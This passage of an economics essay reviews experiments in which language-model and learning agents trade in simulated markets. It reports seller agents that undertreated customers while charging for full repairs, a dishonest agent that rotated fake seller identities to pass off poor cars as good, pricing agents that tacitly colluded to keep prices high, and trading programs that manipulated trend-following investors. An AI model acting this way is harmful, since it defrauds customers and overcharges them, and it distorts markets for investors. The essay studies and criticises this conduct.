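The students' figures come from a single session, and sessions can differ a lot. Smith gave two other groups identical cards, and after three periods price dispersion was 13.2% in one and 2.2% in the other. Across his ten main markets, final dispersion ranged from 0.6% to 13.2%. GPT-5.4 mini's 11.7% is within that human range, though near the worse end, while GPT-5.4's 15.6% and Gemini's 28.1% are worse than any of the ten markets. The comparison is rough because supply and demand differed in most of these markets and some ran for fewer periods.

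The instructions also differed. Smith told buyers that they would rather pay their full limit than go without the good, and he told sellers that they should sell at their limit rather than not sell at all. Struski and colleagues told agents to maximise profit and didn't explain how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. Some of the agents' reluctance to trade may simply reflect this. (Neither group earned real money.)

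Smith also warned his students before he closed a period. The agents knew that the number of orders was capped, but not at what number, and nobody called for final offers. They had a written record with numbered turns, though, so from the second round onwards they could have worked out roughly when a round would end. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher cap might have led to more trades, but argue that a slow market is less efficient until it reaches equilibrium. How much this matters in practice depends on how long a turn takes, which they don't report.

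More time would mainly help GPT-5.4. It would help Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini much less, because extra turns can't undo trades that mistaken agents have already made.

Other trading rules might produce different results. Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had already tried Smith's experiment with language models. Prices fluctuated around $2.00 without settling, but dispersion in the first period was 4.2%, compared with 11.8% for Smith's students. Agents posted prices, and the software matched any bid and ask that met. Unlike in the later study, an offer did not have to improve on the best one so far. The models were also different, so the rules may not explain the difference in results.

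### Simple traders and careful ones

Gode and Sunder's random bidders reached an efficiency of about 99%, while Struski and colleagues' GPT-5.4 agents reached 53%. The figures come from different markets, and Struski and colleagues did not test random bidders under their own rules, so we don't know which traders would be more efficient in the same market. Still, the results show that a market can be efficient even when its traders are very simple, and that careful attempts by agents to protect their profits don't guarantee efficiency.

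These results show that market performance can't be inferred from the skill of individual traders. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.4 was the more capable model, or that random bidders understood nothing, would have predicted the wrong outcomes. The results don't prove that fewer errors make a market worse, though. GPT-5.4 agents often ended a round without making a trade that would have earned them money, so many of their decisions were probably errors for their own principals too.

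We also can't expect people to use simple agents just because these agents are good for the market. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find strategies that did better in markets of zero-intelligence traders. A firm in such a market could therefore earn more by switching to a cleverer agent, even if the switch reduced the total surplus.

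## When individually rational choices give bad social outcomes

A choice is individually rational if it is the best one for the agent or its principal, given what everyone else does. An outcome is socially sensible if no other available outcome is better once the gains and losses of everyone affected are weighed. Rational choices lead to sensible outcomes only under certain conditions, which economists know fairly precisely, but optimists about AI agents tend to assume that the outcomes will be sensible.

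### When self-interest is enough

The central result is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in the early 1950s. It has four main conditions: everything people care about has a price, nobody is big enough to influence prices, everybody knows what they are buying, and everybody picks the best option they can afford. When these hold, the market outcome is efficient, meaning that no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

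The proof is short if people only trade things that already exist. Suppose an alternative made someone better off and no one worse off. Anyone better off must have goods that cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else must have goods that cost at least as much as what they have now, since otherwise they could have bought something just as good and had money left over. So all the goods in the alternative would cost more than all the goods that exist, which is impossible.

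Replacing people with agents that make fewer errors helps with the fourth condition but not the other three. An efficient outcome can also be very unequal, so someone who weighs everybody's gains and losses might still reject it.

There are four common ways for self-interest to go wrong:

- Harm to third parties: a trader who sells in a falling market ignores the losses she causes others, which can be large if many agents sell at once.
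- Hidden information: a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new gearbox, and its owner doesn't.
- Market power: sellers who can influence the price may keep it high, as some pricing programs do.
- Wasteful races: firms spend money to beat each other to a prize that does not grow with their spending.

As in the bicycle market, some of these problems destroy surplus and others only transfer it. If a mechanic bills £20 for a filter he never fitted, he gains the £20 that the owner loses. If he fits a £20 filter that does nothing for the car, the money is wasted. A transfer can still be unfair, and it also destroys surplus once it leads owners to stop taking their cars to the garage.

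### Repairs the customer can't judge

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market with this kind of hidden information. Economists call services sold in such markets credence goods, because customers have to trust the seller to tell them what they need. Car repairs, medical treatment and financial advice are examples.

The market has four sellers and four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and fixes only small problems. A customer whose problem is fixed gains 10 minus the price. If it isn't fixed, she gains nothing and still pays. A customer who doesn't buy receives 1.6. The sellers post a price for each treatment, the customers choose a seller, and each seller then learns which problem each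 of its customers has.

Total surplus is highest when every problem is fixed with the cheapest treatment that works. The surplus is then 8 for a small problem and 4 for a big one, which averages 6 per customer, or 24 for four customers.

Without rules, a self-interested seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average, and they will pay at most 3.4 for it. Prices are whole numbers, so competition pushes the price down to 3, the lowest that leaves a profit. Each customer gains 2 on average and the seller gains 1 per customer, for a total gain of 12.

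Half of the possible surplus is lost even though nobody has made an error. On average, two of the four customers have a big problem. For each of them, the market loses the 4 that a proper repair would have created and another 2 that the seller spent on a useless treatment. A seller can't solve this by promising to be honest, because customers can't verify the promise and so won't pay enough to cover the expensive treatment.

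Now suppose customers can verify which treatment they received, so the seller has to charge the price of that treatment. They still don't know which one they needed, but they can work out the seller's incentives from the prices. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 from either treatment. Erlei and Meub assume that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest. Every problem gets the right treatment, the customer pays 5 and gains 5 on average, and the total is 4 × (5 + 1) = 24. A seller who charged 4 and 7 would earn more from the cheap treatment, so customers would expect him to use it every time and would go elsewhere.

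Theory also predicts 24 under a liability rule, which requires sellers to fix the problem but lets them charge either price. Sellers then bill everyone for the expensive treatment, but competition brings that price down to 5, so customers again gain 5. Overcharging doesn't reduce the surplus in this case.

### People and GPT-5.1 agents in the same market

The human data come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), in which 936 students played 16 versions of this market for money, with 16 rounds each. Erlei and Meub repeated four of these versions with GPT-5.1 agents as both sellers and customers, in 15 markets per setting. They gave the sellers either no goal or one of three: to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two parties' total payoff.

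The table covers the markets where customers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. A seller "undertreats" when he gives the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem.

| Sellers | Customers who bought, no rules (%) | Price paid, no rules | Big problems undertreated, no rules (%) | Customers who bought, verifiable (%) | Price paid, verifiable | Big problems undertreated, verifiable (%) |
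|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 5.4 | 73 | 88 | 5.2 | 53 |
| Agents, no stated goal | 77 | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Agents, own payoff | 67 | 3.9 | 100 | 89 | 2.7 | 97 |
| Agents, fairness | 100 | 4.4 | 2 | 94 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Agents, total payoff | 100 | 3.4 | 6 | 100 | 4.3 | 3 |

The agents' fraud rate was close to 0% or 100% depending on their stated goal, and agents without a stated goal behaved like selfish ones. The human rate was in between, partly because people differ from one another. In the version with no rules and no competition, 27% of the human sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, whereas a market of identical agents has no such honest minority.

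The customer agents also made mistakes. Erlei and Meub found that they responded to how high prices were and took little notice of the incentives those prices gave sellers. This was clearest in markets that lasted a single round. With verification, sellers told to maximise their own payoff typically charged 5 and 9. No customers came, although these prices gave sellers no reason to cheat and would have left a customer with 3 on average, compared with 1.6 for staying away. Sellers without a stated goal charged 4 and 7 and attracted every customer, even though those prices made undertreatment profitable and left customers with an expected gain of only 1. Human customers did not do much better, as students who played customers in the market without rules earned 1.21 per round and would have earned more by staying away.

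Erlei and Meub conclude that the agents' markets were generally more efficient than the human ones, but that verification helped people and did not reliably help agents. They report that with verification, efficiency fell from 47% to 9% for agents without a stated goal and rose from 13% to 34% for people.

These efficiency figures aren't comparable. Human sellers received 1.6 when they had no customers, whereas the agents received nothing. The agents' markets also happened to differ in how many customers had big problems. The reported profits imply that the cheap treatment was enough for about 63% of customers in the market without rules but only 40% in the one with verification, although it was supposed to be 50% on average in both. Since the sellers undertreated almost every customer with a big problem in both markets, this difference can explain the whole fall in efficiency.

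Total income can be recalculated from the reported rates of buying and mistreatment, counting exactly half the problems as big and giving idle sellers nothing:

| Sellers | No rules | Treatment verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for self-interested sellers | 12 | 24 |
| People | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Agents, no stated goal | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Agents, own payoff | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Agents, fairness | 21.7 | 20.0 |
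| Agents, total payoff | 22.5 | 23.1 |

On this basis, people did slightly better than agents without a concern for others, and verification raised those agents' total income a little instead of lowering it. The small gap in the market without rules may not mean much, because paying human sellers when they were idle could have changed how they set prices.

For agents with no stated goal, verification mainly transferred money. It stopped sellers from charging for the expensive treatment when they had provided the cheap one, so the average price fell by 2. But sellers kept providing the cheap treatment, so customers who bought were no more likely than before to have their problem fixed. Total income rose slightly because more customers bought.

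Verification doesn't reliably help people either. Dulleck and colleagues describe its overall effect as "at best a minor" one. When they assigned each customer to a single seller, efficiency was 18% without verification and 16% with it. Verification raised efficiency only when sellers competed.

When customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, human sellers in the market with verification undertreated 36% of big problems, down from 53%. Agents with no stated goal still undertreated 99%. In the market without rules, being recognisable reduced these agents' undertreatment from 100% to 87%, but it did not reduce undertreatment by agents told to maximise their own payoff.

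Liability worked in both human and agent markets. With competing human sellers and no verification, it raised efficiency from 13% to 92%. In the single-round agent markets, every customer took part once sellers had to fix the problem. But liability is hard to enforce because, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, a court often can't tell whether a treatment succeeded, for example whether a patient is still in pain.

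### The race to be first

Professional traders can also waste money when they have good information and make correct decisions. When the price of a share index future changes in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. In what traders call latency arbitrage, the first firm to accept such an offer makes an almost certain profit at the expense of whoever posted it.

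Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that the cause is that exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if several firms see the same news simultaneously, one of them gets all the profit from trading on it, so each firm has a reason to pay for a slightly faster connection.

Suppose six equally fast firms share prizes worth £60 million a year, or £10 million each, and a faster link costs £8 million a year. If only one firm buys the link, it wins every prize and makes £52 million, so the others have to buy it too. Once they all have it, each firm wins £10 million again but keeps only £2 million. Together they spend £48 million a year and are just as likely to win as before. Each firm was still right to buy the link, because without it the firm would win nothing.

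These races had been hard to measure because ordinary market data show only the winning order. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also used the failed orders, taken from nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages in autumn 2015. The typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

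Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost about 0.004% to 0.005% of the value traded, or around 50p on a £10,000 trade. Extrapolated to share markets worldwide, the total is about $5 billion a year. This is the value of the prizes, most of which other traders pay to the fast firms. The waste is what the firms spend trying to win, which will approach the value of the prizes if they keep investing until racing is barely profitable. More is lost if higher trading costs deter investors from making worthwhile trades.

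The rule of serving orders in the order they arrive dates from the era of human traders. It did less harm then because people could not have exploited a lead of a few millionths of a second. Still, Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading has clearly lowered the cost of trading since then, even with the races.

Aquilina and colleagues discuss changing the trading rule. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and then matches them all at a single price, so traders compete on price and a tiny lead rarely matters. They estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut what investors pay to trade by 17%. Improving each firm's trading program would only speed up the race to trade first.

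### Price wars and fake sellers

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested language-model agents in two simulated markets where they expected self-interest to do damage. In the first, five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive daily, compare a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. If the firms split the customers evenly, each sells six units a day and needs a price of about $1.33 to cover its costs before tax. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

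When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. These firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. The survivors then took advantage of the lack of competition, and prices ended at about $3.40 to $3.70. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices ended at $1.94. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even after Karten and colleagues had told all five firms to keep their prices above cost.

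The undercutting that Karten and colleagues describe as "locally rational but globally destructive" probably wasn't locally rational. A firm that sells below cost loses money on every unit, so it profits only if it outlasts its rivals and recovers the losses later. Most of these firms didn't. The firms run by Claude faced the same customers and costs and avoided the price war, so many of the other agents' decisions were probably plain errors. The speed race is a better example of individually rational choices producing a bad outcome, since no firm can improve its position by leaving.

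Bankruptcies are also a poor measure of surplus. One firm that serves everyone pays $2 a day in overheads, whereas five firms pay $10. If customers would still buy at $3.40, the survivor's high price transfers surplus from them to the firm. Total surplus falls when customers go without, which probably happened to some extent, since sales generally dropped as firms left. But Karten and colleagues base the "welfare" part of each model's score on the share of firms that survive, so it can't separate these effects.

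The second market has 12 sellers and 12 buyers of used cars. A single dishonest agent controls several of the sellers and describes poor cars as good ones. When one identity gets too many bad reviews, the agent replaces it with a new one with a clean reputation. This is profitable because new identities cost nothing, but it makes reviews less useful to everyone.

The buyers coped fairly well. The dishonest agent earned less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three of the 12 sellers, and 10–17% when it controlled nine. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as buyers turned down more cars. Some of that caution was surely sensible, because only three honest sellers were left. In the test with six fake sellers, telling the buyers to check each price and description against the seller's reputation cut the dishonest agent's share of revenue by roughly 30%.

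These results are preliminary. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the 67% for GPT-5.4 means ten of 15 firms failed. According to their profit formula, firms lost 5% of their cash to tax every day, which made it hard to build up reserves. The experiments included no human firms or buyers, so we can't tell whether people would have done better or worse.

### Telling agents to consider the customer

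Selfish agents caused much of the damage in the repair market, so an obvious remedy is to give agents some concern for others. In Erlei and Meub's markets, this helped far more than verification did. By the recalculated figures, it raised total income in the market without rules from about 11 to about 22, out of a possible 24.

Customers received more than the whole gain, because sellers earned less. Without rules, sellers with no stated goal earned 2.04 each per round, while those told to be fair earned about nothing (−0.01) and those told to maximise the total payoff lost 0.82. A lower price takes from the seller exactly what it gives the customer, so an agent told to maximise only the total has no reason to cover its costs. It does have a reason to set its price low enough to attract every customer. A real firm that used such an agent would eventually run out of money.

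A fairness goal can also reduce total surplus. Suppose a seller charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and a customer has a small problem. The cheap treatment gives the seller 2 and the customer 6. The expensive one gives them 2 each, which is equal but leaves the customer 4 worse off and the seller no better off. Agents told to be fair gave the expensive treatment to 26% of customers with small problems in the market without rules and to 39% in the market with verification. Human sellers did this too. When they set prices that earned them the same from either treatment in the verified market without competition, they gave the expensive one to 40% of customers with small problems.

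With verification, sellers may even earn more by being fair. Those told to be fair earned 0.85 per round, compared with 0.69 for those with no stated goal and 0.54 for those told to maximise their own payoff. But all the sellers in a market had the same goal, so the comparison doesn't show what one firm would earn if it switched alone. In the market without rules, that firm would probably earn less, because treating every customer properly costs 4 on average, twice as much as undertreating them all, and customers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra.

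The calculation changes if customers can see the agent's goal. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, predicts that customers will pay 5 if they know that a seller wants to maximise the total payoff, because they can count on having their problem fixed, as under liability. The seller then earns 1 per customer, and still overcharges because that leaves the total unchanged. A selfish rival can offer customers an expected gain of only 2, compared with 5 from this seller. In experiments with people, sellers who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a language-model agent whose goal was visible. When the goal was hidden, customers trusted agents less than they trusted human sellers.

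A firm could therefore profit from using an unselfish agent, provided customers can be sure that the agent follows its published goal. Otherwise the firm could advertise an unselfish goal, attract customers at a price of 5 and then undertreat them, earning 3 per customer instead of 1.

Firms would be more willing to adopt the training that Karten and colleagues tried, because it favours sellers. They used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep its price steady and above cost. When firms without this training competed with trained ones, their survival rate rose from 0% to 68%. Prices settled near $2, well above the roughly $1.33 needed to cover costs if the firms split the customers evenly. Customers paid for at least part of this stability, and a competition authority might question why five rivals had all installed software that doesn't follow price cuts.

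## Agents that keep prices high without being told to

Karten and colleagues had to train their agents to hold prices steady. In other experiments, pricing agents have kept prices high without such training, instructions to do so or any way to talk to each other. Economists use "collusion" for any conduct by rivals that keeps their profits above the competitive level, and call it tacit when the rivals have made no agreement.

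### Why a seller may refuse to undercut

Suppose two shops sell the same phone case, which costs each of them £4, and both charge £9. Prices are in whole pounds. Ten customers come every round and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, so each shop makes a profit of £25. If one shop cuts its price to £8, it serves all ten customers and makes £40 that round. But its rival charges £4 in every later round, so neither shop makes any further profit.

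Let δ be the value today of £1 of profit in the next round. It is less than 1 if the owner is impatient or thinks the market may not last. Keeping the price at £9 is worth

25 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 25 / (1 − δ),

which is £40 or more if δ is at least 0.375. An owner who values next round's profit at 37.5p in the pound or more does at least as well by leaving the price alone. The owners needn't agree on anything, or even speak, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. The threat is believable too, because once one shop charges £4 the other can't earn anything at any price, so it loses nothing by charging £4 as well.

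A shop that changes its prices daily should easily meet this condition, since tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's. But the price may still be low, because if each shop expects the other to charge £4 whatever happens, neither can gain by charging more. Both outcomes are possible in theory, so only experiments and market data can show which one agents reach.

Collusion is harder with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the profit at £9 but can still win every customer by undercutting:

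| Sellers | Profit each at £9 | Profit from undercutting once | Smallest δ at which holding the price pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £25.00 | £40 | 0.375 |
| 3 | £16.67 | £40 | 0.583 |
| 4 | £12.50 | £40 | 0.688 |
| 5 | £10.00 | £40 | 0.750 |
| 10 | £5.00 | £40 | 0.875 |

If all ten customers still buy at £9, together they pay £50 more than they would at £4. The sellers gain that £50, so total surplus stays the same. But if a case is worth only £7 to two of the customers, those two don't buy, and total surplus falls by £6.

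### Programs that learned from their profits

Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could reach high prices on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation. It updates the table after every round and tries random prices less often over time.

Each program set prices for one of two firms whose products differed slightly, so a small price cut attracted only some of the rival's customers. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the programs learned to punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price. Because the punishment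 ended, it was milder than the one in the phone-case example, which lasts forever.

Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation, because the programs needed long and costly training and a competitor could easily exploit them. Some economists also questioned whether the programs had really learned to collude. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin, and by den Boer and co-authors, in which prices end up high because the programs experiment too little to learn that undercutting is profitable, not because the threat of a price war deters them.

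### Language models in the same market

Language models don't need the long training, because their developers have already trained them on other material. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and his co-authors used. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and nobody told it that its rival was also a program.

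Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor.

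Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the version that mentioned lower prices, they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the other, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum. When asked by Fish and colleagues, those agents also correctly answered that undercutting increases sales. A merchant who picked either version could therefore overcharge customers without intending to.

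The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences they wrote mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had the first time. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.025 to 0.05 on average.

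The agents also reacted to each other much as the theory requires. Each tended to follow the other's price cuts and increases, and the reaction to a cut faded over several rounds.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The price averaged 1.79 under the instructions that had produced the highest prices with GPT-4. Each firm earned an average of 27.2 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under a monopoly. The increase over competition was 43% of the possible gain from collusion. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, but the firms using it gained less from this than those using GPT-4 had.

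Agents that buy can also collude. In another test, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments each kept 11.5% of that value as profit on average, whereas agents reminded that higher bids win more auctions kept 0.6%. The extra profit came from the seller, but total surplus did not change, because one of the two bidders got the item either way.

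### Four sellers, four models

Collusion is easiest with two sellers. Lee tested four sellers in a larger version of the same market. He used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Who sets the four prices | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion (%) | Runs near the monopoly profit, of 20 | Runs in which prices settled, of 20 |
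|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15 | 4 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 19 | 20 |
| One of each model | 1.41 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The Claude agents usually settled within 15 rounds on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 and stayed there. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts. The prompt contained nothing about coordination, yet the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents used words like "collude" or "collusion" in 21–34% of their notes.

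High prices reduce total surplus in this market because they lead some customers to buy nothing. Under Lee's demand formula, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price lowers customers' surplus by 0.66 per round and raises the four sellers' combined profit by 0.48. The difference of 0.18, about 13% of total surplus, is lost.

Some agents set prices that were too high even for the sellers. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed there. In those four markets, each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, and about 93% of potential demand went unserved. The agents' notes described this as a stable, cooperative outcome. GPT-5 nano's prices drifted for all 200 rounds and usually ended between 2.8 and 3.2. These agents erred by any standard, since both customers and the sellers they work for lose.

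The successful colluders may have made a mistake too. If three firms charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to 1.50, it raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. In theory, the fear of retaliation should stop it. But after round 30, Claude agents answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 18% of the time, and Gemini agents 22%. A firm whose agent tested this might have found that it could undercut and get away with it. (The figures include undercuts of a single cent, so a large one might have provoked a stronger response.)

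In mixed markets, Claude and DeepSeek did profit from this tolerance. They charged slightly less than Gemini, which kept the price up, and earned more. Fish and colleagues found the same when they gave the two firms different instructions. The agent with the reminder about lower prices charged less than its rival and earned more.

Customers are not necessarily safe when rival firms use different models. The market with one agent of each model was close to competitive on average, but the market that mixed Gemini and Claude was not. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, and no individual mixture had a statistically significant effect after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

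In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied pairs of firms that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that pairs with different models colluded about as much as pairs with the same model. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

That experiment builds on one by Lin and co-authors, in which two firms could each make the same two products and each had lower costs for a different one. GPT agents tended to divide the market, with each firm leaving its rival the product that the rival could make more cheaply. Customers then face a monopolist for each product, but that monopolist is also the lower-cost producer, so some of the firms' extra profit may come from lower costs.

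### Do people collude less?

Lee, citing Huck and co-authors (2004), writes that theory predicts collusion is harder with more sellers and that laboratory experiments with people confirm this. With four sellers, people should find collusion hard to sustain, but Claude and Gemini still collected over 70% of the possible gain from it. Agents are therefore most likely to be worse for customers than people are in markets with about four or more sellers. People collude more easily when there are only two sellers, so handing the pricing to agents may change less there.

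This is an inference, because neither Lee nor Fish and colleagues tested people. It also doesn't hold for every model, since the DeepSeek markets are an exception. A direct test would need to put people and software in comparable markets, as Werner (2021) and Kasberger and co-authors (2026) did in their oligopoly experiments. It would also have to vary the number of sellers, because a comparison at one market size could miss the difference or exaggerate it.

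People and agents also seem to respond differently to impatience. By the logic of the phone-case example, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, and Fish and colleagues cite an experiment in which Feinberg and Husted (1993) found this effect in people. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit now is always better than profit later, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. They didn't tell the agents how much better, though, and an owner in the phone-case example who valued next round's profit at only half of this round's would still do best to hold the price.

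Human managers don't always set the most profitable price for their firm. Fish and colleagues describe a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), in which managers with lower cognitive skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how much it would earn. These managers set lower prices, got into more price wars and made less profit, so their errors saved customers money at their firms' expense. An agent that corrected these errors would earn more for the firm, but customers would pay more.

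### When a high price isn't collusion

Struski and colleagues object to treating prices above the competitive level as evidence of collusion. The inference assumes that agents that don't collude would reach the competitive price, but agents in their double auctions often failed to reach it. Agrawal and co-authors suggested in 2025 that repeated one-cent price cuts are a sign of collusion. Struski and colleagues question this too, since the agents may just be anchoring on the offers they can see.

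GPT-5 nano illustrates the objection. Its average price was the highest of any market Lee tested, but its agents hardly ever wrote about cooperation, never settled on a price and earned less than competing firms would have. The objection is weaker for the GPT-4 experiment, where agents responded to each other's prices and a plan to avoid price wars made them charge more. It is harder to rule out for GPT-5.2, because the only evidence for that result is prices and profits.

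Customers pay the same price whatever the cause, but the cause affects what will happen as agents improve. A more capable agent should be less likely to get stuck at 3.00 or let its price drift without a plan. But it may also notice sooner that its rival retaliates and that leaving the price alone earns more.

The simulated markets are also very simple. The same firms compete for 200 or 300 rounds, their costs never change and no new firm can enter, although high prices would normally attract one. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when they added random changes in demand or gave one firm a better product. Their agents couldn't communicate, though, and communication could make collusion easier. In a separate test by Andon Labs, which Fish and colleagues cite, language models that could talk to each other used that ability to collude.

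### What happened at German petrol stations

Field evidence answers some of these objections. According to Lee, Assad and co-authors (2024) found that in German markets with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software were only better at estimating what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen when one station adopted it. The results are consistent with the software learning to respond to a rival's software.

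The comparison also has a rough human baseline, because it measures the same stations before and after they adopted the software. It isn't an experiment, though, because owners chose when to adopt it, and something else could have changed at the same time.

Prices can rise without collusion when only one firm has faster software. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that this raises prices for all sellers, presumably because a slow seller gains little from a price cut that its rival will match at once. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and co-authors (2026), who found that the gap between price and cost grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could reflect collusion, or each firm getting better at setting prices on its own.

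Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement, so customers may pay cartel prices without anyone having done something a court can punish.

### Speculators who hold back

Traders in financial markets rarely set the price themselves, but they can collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Every thousand shares they buy pushes the price up by £1, and they pay the final price for every share. If each buys 4,000, the price rises to £108 and each earns £16,000. Neither could earn more by changing only her own order. If each buys 3,000, the price rises only to £106 and each earns £18,000.

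Holding back can break down as easily as the £9 price for phone cases. A speculator who buys 4,000 shares while the other buys 3,000 earns £20,000, so each needs a reason to expect that cheating will reduce her later profits. If both hold back, the price stays £6 below the share's real value instead of £4, which makes it a less accurate guide to that value for everyone else.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market of this kind with Q-learning programs as the informed speculators. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

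How the programs colluded depended on how much noise there was in the market, meaning trading unrelated to the asset's value. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes two mechanisms. With little noise, the programs learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and that the others would then trade aggressively too. With a lot of noise, they stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results that were mostly bad luck. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate noise levels, neither mechanism worked well enough to produce collusion.

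The noisy markets are an unusual case in which errors are profitable. Each program is wrong to avoid aggressive trading, but they all earn more because they all make the same mistake. A single speculator with a better program could take advantage of the others, and if everyone switched to better programs, the price would become more accurate.

These simulations had no human traders. Goldstein writes that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent because they think people would struggle to collude without them, but this is an assumption, not a measurement. He also argues that simulations of AI agents are more reliable than laboratory experiments with people, since awareness of being in a laboratory can't affect a program's behavior. But a program that learned in a simulated market may behave differently in a real one, where rivals use other methods and conditions change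 while it learns.

People may keep some advantages, such as sources of information that programs lack, although programs are better at learning from market data. Goldstein reports that early theoretical work on markets with both people and programs suggests that people may still do better in many cases.

### Exploiting investors who follow trends

In further work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs the ability to plan ahead, and some of them learned to manipulate the market at the expense of investors who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* presented this research in October 2026; the working paper dates from 2025.

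Suppose good news raises the value of a share from £100 to £110. Informed speculators all buy at once and push the price to £115. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to £120. The speculators then sell to them above £110 before the price falls back. The speculators profit from the overshoot as well as the news, and the trend-followers are left with shares they overpaid for. The same scheme works in reverse with bad news.

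This kind of collusion is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion, as Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the price is far above the share's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a speculator who stopped cooperating. The programs overcame both problems by basing their trades on whether the price had crossed certain thresholds. They settled on this strategy when trend-following was strong, and it made the market considerably more fragile.

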